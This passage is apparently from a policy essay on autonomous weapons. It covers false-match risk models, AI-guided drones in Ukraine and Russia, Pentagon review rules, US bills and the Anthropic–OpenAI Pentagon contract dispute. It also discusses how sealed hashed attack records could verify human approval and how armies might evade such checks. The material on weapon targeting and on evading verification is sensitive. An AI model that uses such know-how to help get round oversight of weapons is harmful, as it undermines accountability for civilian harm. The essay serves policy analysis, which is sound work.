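Even tanks are not an entirely safe target to specify. Many towns in eastern Europe display an old tank as a war memorial. Russia and Ukraine both use tanks of Soviet design, so a target profile that specifies only "tank" may not distinguish friend from enemy. A tank may also be next to a clinic. The ICRC claims only that restricting targets to military objectives by nature makes the risk significantly lower, which seems right. States nevertheless dropped this restriction from their common text.

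### An illustrative risk model

A simple model shows how the limits interact. Its numbers are invented:

expected wrong attacks = (look-alikes present + look-alikes arriving per hour × hours) × chance of a false match

A look-alike is anything the weapon should leave alone but might mistake for a target. Suppose ten are present, and the weapon has a 2 percent chance of mistaking each one for a target and attacking it. If the mission is too short for more to arrive, the expected number of wrong attacks is 0.2 (10 × 0.02), or one every five missions on average. If the search lasts two hours and ten more arrive each hour, the expected number rises to 0.6 (30 × 0.02).

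| Illustrative mission | Look-alikes | Chance of a false match | Expected wrong attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief search | 10 | 2% | 0.2 |
| Two hours | 30 | 2% | 0.6 |
| Two hours, half the area | 15 | 2% | 0.3 |
| Half an hour, full area | 15 | 2% | 0.3 |
| Two hours, stricter profile | 30 | 0.5% | 0.15 |
| Two hours, at most two attacks | 30 | 2% | About 0.57 |

Shortening the mission helps most where there is a lot of traffic, but ten look-alikes were there from the start, so only a smaller area or a better profile can bring the number below 0.2. Halving the area halves the risk only if traffic is equally dense everywhere. Otherwise the reduction depends on which part is left out, since nearly all the look-alikes might be on the main road and none in a bog.

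The cap on attacks makes little difference in the table because the calculation treats false matches as independent, but software errors often have a common cause. Suppose instead that all 30 look-alikes are the same local model of tractor, and that there is a 2 percent chance that the profile matches that model. Otherwise there are no false matches. Without a cap, the average is still 0.6 mistaken attacks per mission, but the weapons now attack all 30 tractors in one mission out of 50 and none in the rest. A cap of two attacks cuts the average to 0.04. Caps therefore mainly protect against undiscovered faults. They matter for swarms and reusable weapons, since a single munition that explodes on its first target can attack only once anyway.

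The model leaves out several factors that could make the outcome worse. A circling drone may examine the same truck repeatedly, and if each of five looks carried an independent 2 percent risk, the truck's total risk would be nearly 10 percent. The model also excludes harm to people standing near a correctly identified target. If the tanks drove away before the munitions arrived, the expected number of wrong attacks would still be 0.6, but there would be no military benefit.

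Measured values for the chance of a false match are hard to find. Calculating one requires counting all the look-alikes a weapon's sensors picked up, including those it did not attack. A drone without a data link sends back no video and usually destroys itself. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that such attacks may also leave investigators no operator logs or footage.

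Published success rates do not show whether drones hit the right targets. CSIS's figure of 70 to 80 percent for self-navigating drones, for example, measures only how often they engage a target. If software steered a drone into a farmer's truck, the attack might well count as a success unless someone checked what it had hit.

### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

A piloted drone often loses its link just before impact, when it is flying low and close to enemy jammers. The link-loss drone uses terminal guidance to complete the attack without the link. After the pilot marks the target on the screen, the software follows that part of the picture from frame to frame and steers the drone into the target.

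According to CSIS, the distance at which drones can recognise and lock on to a target grew from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian news outlet, reported in May 2026 that the software takes over for the last several hundred metres. A drone flying at, say, 100 kilometres an hour would cover 1 kilometre in 36 seconds.

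The use of such drones has grown quickly. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about one for every 200 drones it built that year. In June 2025, *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025) still described a race to develop and deploy them. But according to Trench Art, terminal guidance spread widely among small quadcopters during 2025 and reached longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. A defence source told Janes in September 2026 that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet drones over the previous three months, most of them with AI guidance and targeting.

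Pilots say the extra guidance helps a great deal. According to The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, one pilot who struck what appeared to be a Russian tank about 20 kilometres away told Reuters that there was "absolutely no way" to reach it without the guidance. But CSIS reports that Ukrainian forces expected a hit within a "reasonable radius", not at an exact point on the target. That may be good enough against a truck on an empty road, but it is more worrying if the truck is parked outside a shop.

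Interceptor drones, which attack other drones in the air, have some of the highest reported success rates, up to 95 percent with AI assistance according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* They suit preset limits unusually well because an attack drone is a military object by nature, and few civilian objects over a front line resemble one.

### Drones that choose their own targets

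With terminal guidance, a pilot chooses the target. There is growing evidence that drones in Ukraine have also chosen targets themselves, although much of it comes from developers or officials on one side of the war.

The earliest reported case is a Ukrainian test from around mid-2024. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer, said that ten drones flew towards Russian positions near Bakhmut with no connection to their operators, under the rule "everything it sees will be killed". People later flew other drones over the area and found that the attack had hit a couple of soldiers and one truck. Ukraine has not confirmed the test. Its defence ministry's rules require a person to verify targets in the final stage, so the test would have violated them if they already applied.

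A 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report, relayed by Firstpost, described three Ukrainian drones that jointly decided when to strike a Russian position. This was a smaller step, because the drones were already flying towards it and reportedly decided only the timing.

The Hornet may matter much more because there are so many of them. *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (Modern Ghana, 2026) quotes George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, as saying that it can "independently select its target". But Meduza (2026), summarising a *New York Times* investigation in August, reported that armies had so far used machine vision at scale only after an operator had chosen the target. The two accounts are compatible if most Hornets lock on to targets that people have picked, which "AI guidance and targeting" could mean. If most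 Hornets instead search for their own targets, autonomous attacks are already routine.

The Bumblebee, a drone from a company founded by former Google head Eric Schmidt, can operate with or without a pilot, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026). In occupied Crimea, Ukraine has tested a drone that chooses targets with no radio connection to a pilot. Mykhailo Fedorov, the defence minister until his removal in the summer of 2026, said it was not yet in mass production (*Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*).

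The best-documented Russian case is the attack that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. A pilot was unlikely, because investigators found cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and about six drones flew together while none transmitted a radio signal. The wreckage also contained a small Nvidia computer, which does not rule out a pilot by itself, but it held pictures of the terrain that the drone could use to navigate. The evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, and the wreckage that journalists photographed was from other drones.

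In Kramer (2026), *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, officials and experts say they think people programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where it was to find its exact target, most likely propane tanks. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) adds that the drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded before reaching the station.

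The preset limits in this attack were quite tight. The area was one petrol station, the target profile was probably one kind of tank, and the drone could explode only once. As far as anyone knows, there was no false match. But unless Russia had reason to think the station served a military purpose, it was a civilian object, and the people who chose it were responsible for that choice. Limits restrict a weapon to what its user wants to attack, so they offer little protection if the user chooses the wrong target.

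### When an earlier choice still counts

A pilot who marks one truck half a minute before impact has clearly chosen that truck, while the users of the Harpy have chosen a type of radar and an area. The table shows what each choice leaves to the software.

| Weapon | What people choose | What the software chooses | Time in which conditions can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link-loss drone | One vehicle they can see | The path to it | About half a minute from 1 kilometre |
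| Zaporizhzhia drone | One petrol station | Probably which tank to hit | From launch to impact |
| Harpy | An area and a list of radar signals | Which radar to hit, and when | Up to two and a half hours of searching |

If ten new vehicles arrive every hour, as in the risk model, an average of 0.1 would arrive during the link-loss drone's last 36 seconds and 25 during the Harpy's search. The pilot's choice is good evidence of what the drone will hit because the situation has so little time to change. The delay is similar to the one an artillery crew accepts whenever it fires a shell.

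This holds only if the drone stays with the object the pilot marked. Suppose smoke hides the truck for two seconds and the software then detects a different one. If the drone attacks the second truck, the pilot has in effect chosen a type of vehicle rather than a particular one. If it breaks off, the pilot's decision still determines what can be attacked. A treaty or military manual could require drones to break off, which seems more useful than arguing about whether a drone is "autonomous" once its link fails.

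The pilot must also have seen enough to make a decision. A pilot who marks a blurred shape at 2 kilometres because the video is about to cut out has hardly chosen a target. Longer lock-on ranges help against jamming, but they let pilots commit earlier, with a worse view and more time for someone to walk into the target area.

The Harpy's users rely almost entirely on the profile and the area. That may be reasonable for radars, which rarely have civilians nearby, but the munition would not detect a family sheltering next to the antenna. Its preset limits work well for selecting radars but don't account for what else an explosion would destroy. The commander has to judge that for every place in the area where a radar might be.

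Replacing the radar sensor with a camera that looks for trucks would remove most of what made the limits safe. The new munition could have the same area, duration and single warhead but would be much more likely to hit a civilian.

### Changes after launch

The most obvious objection to preset limits is that circumstances can change after they are set. A bus may take on different passengers, the front line may move, or a ceasefire may begin while the munition is still searching. The advocacy group Article 36 quotes the ICRC as telling the GGE in 2019 that assumptions made during planning must have "continuing validity until the execution of the attack".

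The law requires commanders to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one, though defenders of autonomous weapons can point out that it does not expect commanders to foresee everything. If nobody is monitoring the attack, nobody can notice that the target is wrong. An army could then satisfy the duty to cancel by making sure that it learns nothing after launch, which would defeat the purpose of the duty. It is more sensible to treat the loss of contact as a reason to demand tighter limits before launch.

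Short time limits are the best of these because they don't require a sophisticated weapon. If a search ends after ten minutes, there is little time for a ceasefire to begin or a vehicle's passengers to change. Commanders can also rely on information that will still be correct tomorrow, such as the position of a concrete command bunker, rather than the position of a convoy, which may be wrong in five minutes.

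Another possible remedy is to program exceptions, so that the weapon attacks a truck unless it also recognises an ambulance nearby. Article 36 objects to this on several grounds. The law presumes that people and objects are civilian unless there is evidence otherwise, whereas a list of exceptions protects only those the software can recognise. Many kinds of vehicle serve as ambulances, and their markings may be dirty or out of view. An enemy might also paint red crosses on its trucks once it knew that the crosses stopped drones from attacking.

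Article 36 is less concerned about a ship's missile defence that stops firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire, because aircraft appear in a few predictable ways. For other weapons, it proposes that commanders should not assume the software's exceptions will work when they estimate civilian harm. This is a good compromise because the software can still spare an ambulance it happens to recognise, but an officer cannot use that possibility to justify an attack that would otherwise be too dangerous.

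### Targeting people

Limits on area and time can, at least in principle, keep civilians out of an attack, but they cannot exclude soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, because these are the same people the weapon was sent to kill. A soldier who was a lawful target when the drone took off may be legally protected by the time it arrives, so the attack can be wrong even if no civilian enters the area.

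Better recognition does not help much here, because software that finds soldiers more reliably will also find wounded soldiers more reliably, unless it can interpret what they are doing. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law. It mentions the ban on "no quarter", which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. A weapon that kills everyone it detects comes uncomfortably close to fighting on that basis.

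Surrender is a practical problem on a front where soldiers rarely see each other. A Russian prisoner quoted by CSIS said that before he gave himself up he had seen no Ukrainian soldiers, "only drones". If he had met a drone that nobody was watching, no one could have accepted his surrender.

Terminal guidance raises a milder form of the problem because it can lock on to people as well as vehicles, according to UNITED24 Media. A pilot may mark an armed soldier who drops the weapon ten seconds later, after the link has failed. Bullets and shells also carry this risk, but it grows with the distance at which pilots lock on. An army could limit it by allowing only short-range locks on people.

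Supporters of autonomy may reply that a strike on a truck also kills the driver. Article 36 accepts this but objects specifically to profiles meant to identify people. It argues that such profiles reduce a person to a few data points, which it considers dehumanising for soldiers and civilians alike. There is also a practical reason to treat trucks and people differently. A truck's military role changes less quickly than a person's willingness to fight, and the driver can leave the truck.

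Profiles that try to separate combatants from civilians create further dangers. Uniforms may be dirty or missing, so an engineer who needs something a camera can measure might use age, sex or behaviour instead. Article 36 notes that the United States reportedly assumed men of military age were combatants when it counted drone strike casualties. An engineer could easily build the same assumption into a target profile.

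The ICRC also worries that these weapons would spread to other users. Police forces could adopt them, although human rights law allows lethal force only as a last resort, and armed groups could obtain or modify them. The limits one army sets before launch will not constrain someone else who buys the same drone. However, Article 36 (2019) stressed that banning weapons that target people would not be enough, since a weapon that attacks vehicles can also kill many civilians.

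### Machines and rushed people

People make bad decisions about targets too, especially when they are tired or frightened. Kramer reports that some experts therefore argue that weapons should be required to have AI, since an unguided bomb or shell cannot detect what it will hit. A munition that searches for a tank and attacks only if it finds one could well be safer than a barrage on the field where the tank was an hour ago.

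The Ukrainian figures offer some support for this. If an army needs one or two self-guiding drones for a target that used to take eight or nine, perhaps seven fewer explosives land away from the target. The benefit would be largest near towns, where a drone that loses its link may fall on a house.

But these figures are mostly evidence that software steers well, not that it chooses targets better than a pilot. An army can use software to steer while a person still picks the target. The comparison with a rushed human is also fair only if the person has to rush, and a pilot watching a parked truck usually does not.

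As with targeting software, a more accurate system can still make more wrong attacks if it examines more vehicles. Suppose that a rushed operator wrongly attacks 5 percent of look-alikes and the software only 2 percent. If the operator examines ten look-alikes and the software examines 30, the operator makes 0.5 wrong attacks on average and the software 0.6. Preset limits that restricted the software to the same ten would reduce its average to 0.2.

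The case for bounded autonomy is strongest when a munition with tight limits replaces a cruder weapon. For example, a commander who would otherwise shell a wood could send three munitions that attack only armoured vehicles there and stop searching after 20 minutes. The case is much weaker if the commander would otherwise have left the wood alone because there might be people in it. An attack that nobody would have ordered without the munitions would then seem acceptable, and any civilian they killed would be an additional death.

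## Can the controls be enforced and checked?

A rule that a munition must stop searching after 20 minutes fails if the software doesn't enforce the limit or a commander quietly extends it. A military's own officials can test the weapon, read its code and question the commander, but a rival government can't. Even a company that supplies software to its own government may not know how soldiers use it.

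### The Pentagon's senior review

Under Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense puts most autonomous weapons through a senior review twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Three officials must approve each time. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer, take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

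The first review examines the weapon's design and planned use. Officials verify that commanders will be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment, that the design accounts for risks to things that are not targets, and that the developers have a realistic test plan. The second review examines results, including whether the weapon performed reliably in tests that allowed for enemy countermeasures and whether engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages.

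An approval covers particular software, missions, surroundings and targets. If one of these changes substantially, the approval process starts again. For example, an army would need a new approval if it replaced the sensor on a radar-hunting munition with a camera that detects trucks.

The directive exempts from the review semi-autonomous weapons, supervised defences that strike only objects, and autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jammers. A programme office must document why its weapon is exempt, but the directive does not explicitly require anyone outside the programme to confirm the reasons. A Pentagon working group can advise on whether a weapon needs the review, but only if a military service or agency asks.

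The review can also be waived by the deputy secretary of defense, at the request of any of the reviewing officials, in cases of "urgent military need". The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. A waiver does not remove the directive's separate requirements for testing, a legal review and appropriate human judgment, but the senior officials no longer have to confirm that these have been met properly. The defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when it grants a waiver, a provision that LawAI, a legal research institute, lists among the act's notable AI measures. Notification at least gives someone outside the Pentagon a chance to object.

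### What tests and legal reviews can show

Suppose testers show a drone 300 farm vehicles one after another and it attacks none of them. If the true chance of a false match were 1 percent per vehicle, the drone would still have about a 5 percent chance of a perfect score (0.99 to the power of 300). The test therefore rules out error rates above roughly 1 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, but not lower ones. At a 1 percent error rate, a drone that encounters 30 look-alikes per mission would make three wrong attacks every ten missions on average. Ruling out rates above 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 trials without a wrong attack.

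Even from 3,000 trials, testers learn little about how a weapon will handle vehicles that differ from those in the test. The directive calls for realistic conditions and "adaptive adversaries", but testers have to guess what an enemy will do. It also requires that engineers be able to reprogram the software rapidly and that the weapon be retested after changes. These requirements conflict in wartime, because a unit that retrains its recognition software every week can't repeat thousands of live trials each time. The directive encourages simulation, which is much faster, but a simulated tractor is useful only if it looks to the sensor like a real one.

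The testers' independence also matters. The Pentagon's operational test office oversees realistic trials and approves the test plans for major programmes. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), the Pentagon's budget request for the coming year would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

In a legal review, lawyers assess whether soldiers could lawfully use the weapon in the ways the military intends. They might find that a target profile is too crude for use in towns, or that a weapon is indiscriminate in any setting. They can't determine whether a future strike will be proportionate, because that depends on who is near the target at the time. The review is most useful if it sets conditions on the weapon's use, such as a maximum search time, and someone later checks that commanders followed them.

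### Congress and human judgment

The directive is internal policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it, and President Trump ordered the Pentagon to do so in June 2026. Several members of Congress wanted to make human judgment a legal requirement instead.

Democratic US senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* on 8 June. The bill would make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses of autonomy" while providing "continuous and rigorous human oversight". Much of its review process comes from the directive, with some important differences.

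| | Directive 3000.09 | Coons–Reed bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Three senior officials before development and three before fielding | One under secretary, who must consult the vice chairman before fielding |
| How long approval lasts | Until the weapon or its use changes substantially | Three years |
| Supervised defences against sudden or mass attacks | Exempt if they strike objects and protect bases, crewed vehicles or drones | Exempt if they strike objects, whatever they protect |
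| Weapons that nobody monitors continuously | Allowed after review | Allowed if safer than supervised alternatives and no defence committee in Congress objects |
| What officials can waive | The senior review, for urgent military need | An updated legal review, for a real conflict or a compelling national interest |

The bill restricts weapons that operate out of contact more tightly than the directive does. A munition that searches for targets without a radio link could not meet the requirement that personnel "consistently monitor" it. To field one, the Secretary of Defense would have to find it safer and more reliable for the intended use than the supervised weapons that had passed review. Any one of Congress's defence committees could then block it within 30 days. Comparing the weapon with what the military would otherwise use is a sensible test, but the secretary who wants the weapon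 would also make the comparison.

The bill is less clear about what "appropriate levels of human judgment" means. It defines two levels, but they describe how dangerous the weapon would be if it failed, not what a person must do. The operator of a high-risk weapon would know that it is at level 2, but not how much judgment level 2 requires. The bill's ban on lethal force by autonomous weapons "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment" is therefore just as vague.

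Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would set design and safety requirements for semi-autonomous as well as autonomous weapons. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision on "ultimate human responsibility" to the annual defence bill (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, 2026).

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence authorisation act on 10 June. Liang found that it largely follows the Coons–Reed bill and includes substantial parts of Kelly's. The Republican majority accepted the language into the base text, so it had support from both parties. Under the draft, weapons must allow for supervision, have a way to stop an attack and include a fail-safe that lets people take manual control. They must also keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.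 A central repository would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

These requirements are more concrete than the phrase "human judgment". The repository could be especially valuable, since most of what outsiders know about such failures comes from accidents too serious to hide. "Ultimate human responsibility" is weaker, because it could mean only that somebody takes the blame afterwards.

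The House version would require the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updates its directive, but leaves the details to the department. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate bill was still a committee draft. That month the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to put robust guardrails in the final act, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. None of these provisions had become law by early December.

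### The Autonomous Warfare Command

While Congress debated limits, the Pentagon was reorganising to field more drones. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). Each service will create its own component of the command, according to Myers and Tucker's *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

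The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander for the Autonomous Warfare Command by 7 January 2027 and wants the command to begin operating by 1 October, according to a 30 November memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Such a command needs authority from Congress. If Congress does not provide it, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo.

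The command's official mission is to build cheap unmanned weapons quickly and in large numbers. The lack of any mention of human judgment in the mission statement doesn't prove much, because the directive would apply to the command anyway and many unmanned weapons have remote pilots. The more serious concern is that an officer whose job is to field weapons quickly could also judge whether they are ready. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft act would permit a similar command. According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises legislation, the head of that command would be the main operational test authority for robotic and autonomous systems.

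There is a case for this arrangement, because operators often notice problems that a distant test office would miss. Ukraine has improved its drones by putting engineers close to the front. But an officer in that position would be under pressure to overlook rare errors. An independent office could still check a sample of the tests if it had enough staff.

### The Anthropic and OpenAI contracts

On 9 January 2026, Hegseth instructed the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which had signed a $200 million Pentagon contract the previous July, refused. According to the appeals court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the company had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance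 of Americans".

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept. The Pentagon also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry (Grantham-Philips, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, 2026). Amodei refused on 26 February. He publicly accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be important for national defence, but argued that current AI was not reliable enough for them.

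OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within two days. The wording it published allows the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI maintained that the contract refers to those rules as they stood at signing, so a later policy change would not loosen it. It also said it would supply the models only through the cloud, keep its own safety systems running and involve staff with security clearances.

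OpenAI's contract forbids using its models to direct autonomous weapons only where another rule already requires human control. Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgment but permits fully autonomous weapons that pass its review. On a literal reading, OpenAI's models could direct such a weapon, whereas Anthropic's terms would forbid it. The two companies' positions can sound the same because OpenAI described its restriction as a red line against directing autonomous weapons.

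The condition that OpenAI's models run in the cloud may limit their use in autonomous weapons more than the wording about weapons does. A drone that has lost its radio link can't reach a model in a distant data centre, so OpenAI's models could not choose its targets in flight.

On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that the use of Claude presented a supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered Claude's removal within 180 days. Because the Pentagon relied on two different laws, Anthropic sued in two courts, one in Washington and one in San Francisco. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) describes the Washington case, which concerned a 2018 law on the security of federal purchases.

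The courts reached different results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the designation before her was unlawful and violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Axios, 2026) reports that she noted the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after calling the company a risk. She did not believe the Pentagon really feared sabotage. On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that continued use of Claude created a national security risk covered by the 2018 law.

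The September ruling allows the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its systems and contractors' work for it. After a similar split in April, MeriTalk noted that contractors could still use Claude for other work and that other government agencies could still deal with Anthropic. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic was considering further review of the September decision, and Axios expected the government to appeal Lin's ruling. Neither ruling settles whether the military may use AI in fully autonomous weapons.

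### Can a supplier enforce its limits?

A company can enforce a contract only if it finds out about a breach. Breaches are hard to detect on a classified network, where the company may not see what users ask its model or what they do with the answers. Even if it sees the requests, it may not know their purpose. A request to sort photographs of lorries by type could come from a repair depot or from engineers building a target profile.

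Running the model in the cloud gives the supplier more control, because the supplier can keep records, block some requests and end access. But engineers could still use the model to write targeting software or label training images, and then install a much smaller program on the drone. Ukrainian companies already train small recognition models for drones. A contract would have to forbid using the model to help build such programs as well as to control the weapon directly, and the supplier would find the first use much harder to detect.

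A contract that bans only fully autonomous weapons does not cover targeting software if a person approves its suggestions, however quickly. Most proposed treaty rules also leave out such software.

A supplier that can enforce its terms by switching off its model when it suspects a breach could also switch it off by mistake, or during a battle. The Pentagon would have to trust the company's judgment about a classified operation. Lin doubted that the Pentagon feared this from Anthropic, but a military would be foolish to ignore the possibility. The parties could reduce the danger by letting an independent inspector with a security clearance examine the records, and by requiring the supplier to give notice before it switches off the model.

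The democratic objection is that elected governments should decide how a country fights. Hegseth answers to an elected president and to Congress, while Amodei answers to neither voters nor soldiers. If every supplier could add its own conditions, an army might have to follow many different private rules, some sensible and others not. This is a good argument against letting a company secretly alter a model to stop a lawful operation.

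The argument is weaker against a company that openly declines to sell for one purpose. The government can buy from someone else, as the Pentagon did. It can also turn down a company whose terms it dislikes without labeling that company a security risk. And the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to defer to a limit set by a directive that the department had written and could rewrite. A law passed by Congress would have a much better claim to replace a supplier's judgment. But if that law resembled the Coons–Reed bill, it would permit weapons that Anthropic's terms exclude, so the company would still have to decide whether to supply them.

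### Inspecting a weapon that depends on software

Governments can verify some arms treaties by counting missiles or measuring launchers, but a drone that needs its operator's approval for every attack can look identical to one that attacks without it. Sometimes the only difference is a software setting, which the owner could change within hours of an inspection.

Hardware provides some evidence of how a weapon operates. For example, the lack of antennas on the Zaporizhzhia drone made a pilot unlikely, although a drone with an antenna may still attack without a pilot. Inspectors could also check physical limits, since a munition with a ten-minute battery can't search for two hours, whatever its software permits.

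Inspecting a weapon's code would give better evidence, but no military wants a rival to read it. An enemy who knew how the weapon recognised tanks could work out how to disguise them. Inspectors would also need to confirm that every drone ran the code they had read, and that nobody replaced it afterwards.

### Sealed records of each attack

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who belong to ICRAC, proposed in 2013 to verify what people did in each attack instead of what the weapon could do. Their paper, *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, relies on records that a military keeps secret but cannot later alter without detection. In outline, the scheme works like this:

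1. During an attack, the control station records the sensor images, what the operator saw, the operator's commands, the times and who was responsible.
2. A program computes a short code from the whole record, called a cryptographic hash. Changing a single pixel would produce a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash.
3. The military sends the hash to an international body, or stores it in a sealed device, and keeps the record itself.
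4. If someone later questions the attack, or the body picks it for a random check, the military produces the record.
5. Inspectors compute the hash again. If it matches the one deposited earlier, nobody has altered the record since.
6. Inspectors examine the record to see whether a person chose the target.

Suppose a village accuses an army of letting a drone choose its own target. The army produces a record showing that an operator watched a truck for 40 seconds, marked it and authorised the attack. If the army had invented the record after the accusation, its hash would not match the one stored before the accusation. The record could also show that the operator had approved 60 targets in 20 minutes, which would be evidence of how carefully the operator approved the attack, as well as whether they did.

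Random checks could deter cheating even if inspectors saw only a few records. For example, if 50 of an army's 1,000 recorded attacks had no human decision, a random sample of 20 would have about a 64 percent chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 60 would have about a 95 percent chance. This assumes that the army keeps its records honestly and that inspectors recognise violations.

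The hash shows only that the record has not changed since the deposit, so an army could feed false images or commands into the recorder beforehand. A sealed recorder connected directly to the weapon's controls would make this harder, and inspectors could compare the record with satellite pictures or wreckage. An army might also leave an attack out. To catch this, inspectors would need other evidence of the attack and would have to find that it had no matching hash. That could work for a strike on a town but perhaps not for one of hundreds along a front line.

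The method works best for checking human approval. If a drone loses its link in the last seconds, the control station would still hold proof that a pilot had marked the target. For a munition that searches alone and then explodes, the station might hold only the preset limits. That record could prove that a commander confined the search to one wood for 20 minutes, but not what the software detected before the attack.

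Governments have several reasons to resist. The records would show how well their sensors work, how quickly their soldiers react and perhaps where those soldiers were. Even the number of hashes could reveal how many attacks an army was making, although the army could hide this by depositing one hash for a whole day's records or by adding dummy hashes. Commanders might worry that an enemy could tamper with the recorder, or that prosecutors would use the records in war crimes trials. An army would also have to keep cooperating with inspectors during a war, possibly while its enemy refused to.

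Some of these concerns are legitimate, but they are mostly about sharing records rather than making them. The Senate committee's draft would already require American weapons to keep records of target selection. Governments could start by keeping sealed records for their own investigators and depositing only the hashes abroad. They could decide later who may ask to see a record, and the early records could still be checked.

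### Fear of a faster rival

Verification matters because a government that keeps human approval may worry that its rival has secretly dropped it. A simple game shows when this fear should change the government's behaviour. Two countries each choose whether to keep human approval or automate their attacks. The table gives country A's result in three situations, on an invented scale from 0 (worst) to 4 (best). The game is symmetrical, so country B faces the same choices.

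| What the countries do | Speed decides the war | Speed matters mainly against an automated rival | Speed hardly matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep approval | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only A automates | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Only B automates | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Both automate | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If speed decides the war, A does better by automating whether or not B does. A gets 4 instead of 3 if B doesn't automate, and 1 instead of 0 if B does. B reasons the same way, so both automate and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if neither automated. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and promises alone won't solve it.

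In the middle column, automating first brings more trouble than advantage, perhaps because the weapons hit friendly forces or start fights that nobody wanted. Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer warned in 2017 that autonomous weapons on two sides could react to each other and escalate a crisis before people could intervene. A should automate here only if it expects B to. If *p* is the chance that B keeps human approval, keeping approval gives A an average of 3*p* and automating gives it *p* + 1, so approval is better when *p* is above one half. Sealed records would be most useful here, because they only need to make each side reasonably confident that the other isn't cheating, even if cheating remains possible.

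When speed hardly matters, A should keep human approval even if B automates, because a payoff of 2 is better than 1. This is probably true of most attacks on parked trucks or fixed buildings, so a government that gives up human approval for them because "the enemy will do it" is acting against its own interests.

Even in the first situation, restraint can survive if the countries face each other repeatedly and each discovers cheating quickly. A country that secretly automates gains 1 in each round until its rival finds out and automates too, after which it loses 2 in each round compared with mutual restraint. Cheating rarely benefits a country whose rival finds out after one round, but after five undetected rounds the cheater has gained 5 and may have won the war. The risk of late detection makes a software setting particularly dangerous, because a country can keep its promise for years and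 break it on the first day of fighting.

Governments can also reduce the incentive to use self-guiding drones. Radio jamming favours these drones over piloted ones, but it can't affect piloted drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. Russia and Ukraine both fly such drones. Within the cable's range, a pilot can watch the target until impact, so the army has little to gain by letting the drone choose.

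## Which partial limits on weapons have held?

Governments have several times agreed to restrict a weapon without banning it, and some of those agreements are about 30 years old. These agreements are a better test of whether compromises fail than the talks on autonomous weapons, which by November 2026 had produced only a mandate to keep drafting.

### Landmines with a time limit

A landmine is about the simplest autonomous weapon, because it attacks whatever steps on it. By the mid-1990s, mines from earlier wars had been killing and injuring civilians for years in countries such as Cambodia and Angola. In May 1996, CCW states amended the convention's protocol on mines. They restricted where mines may be placed, how long they may stay active and how hard they may be to detect, but did not ban them.

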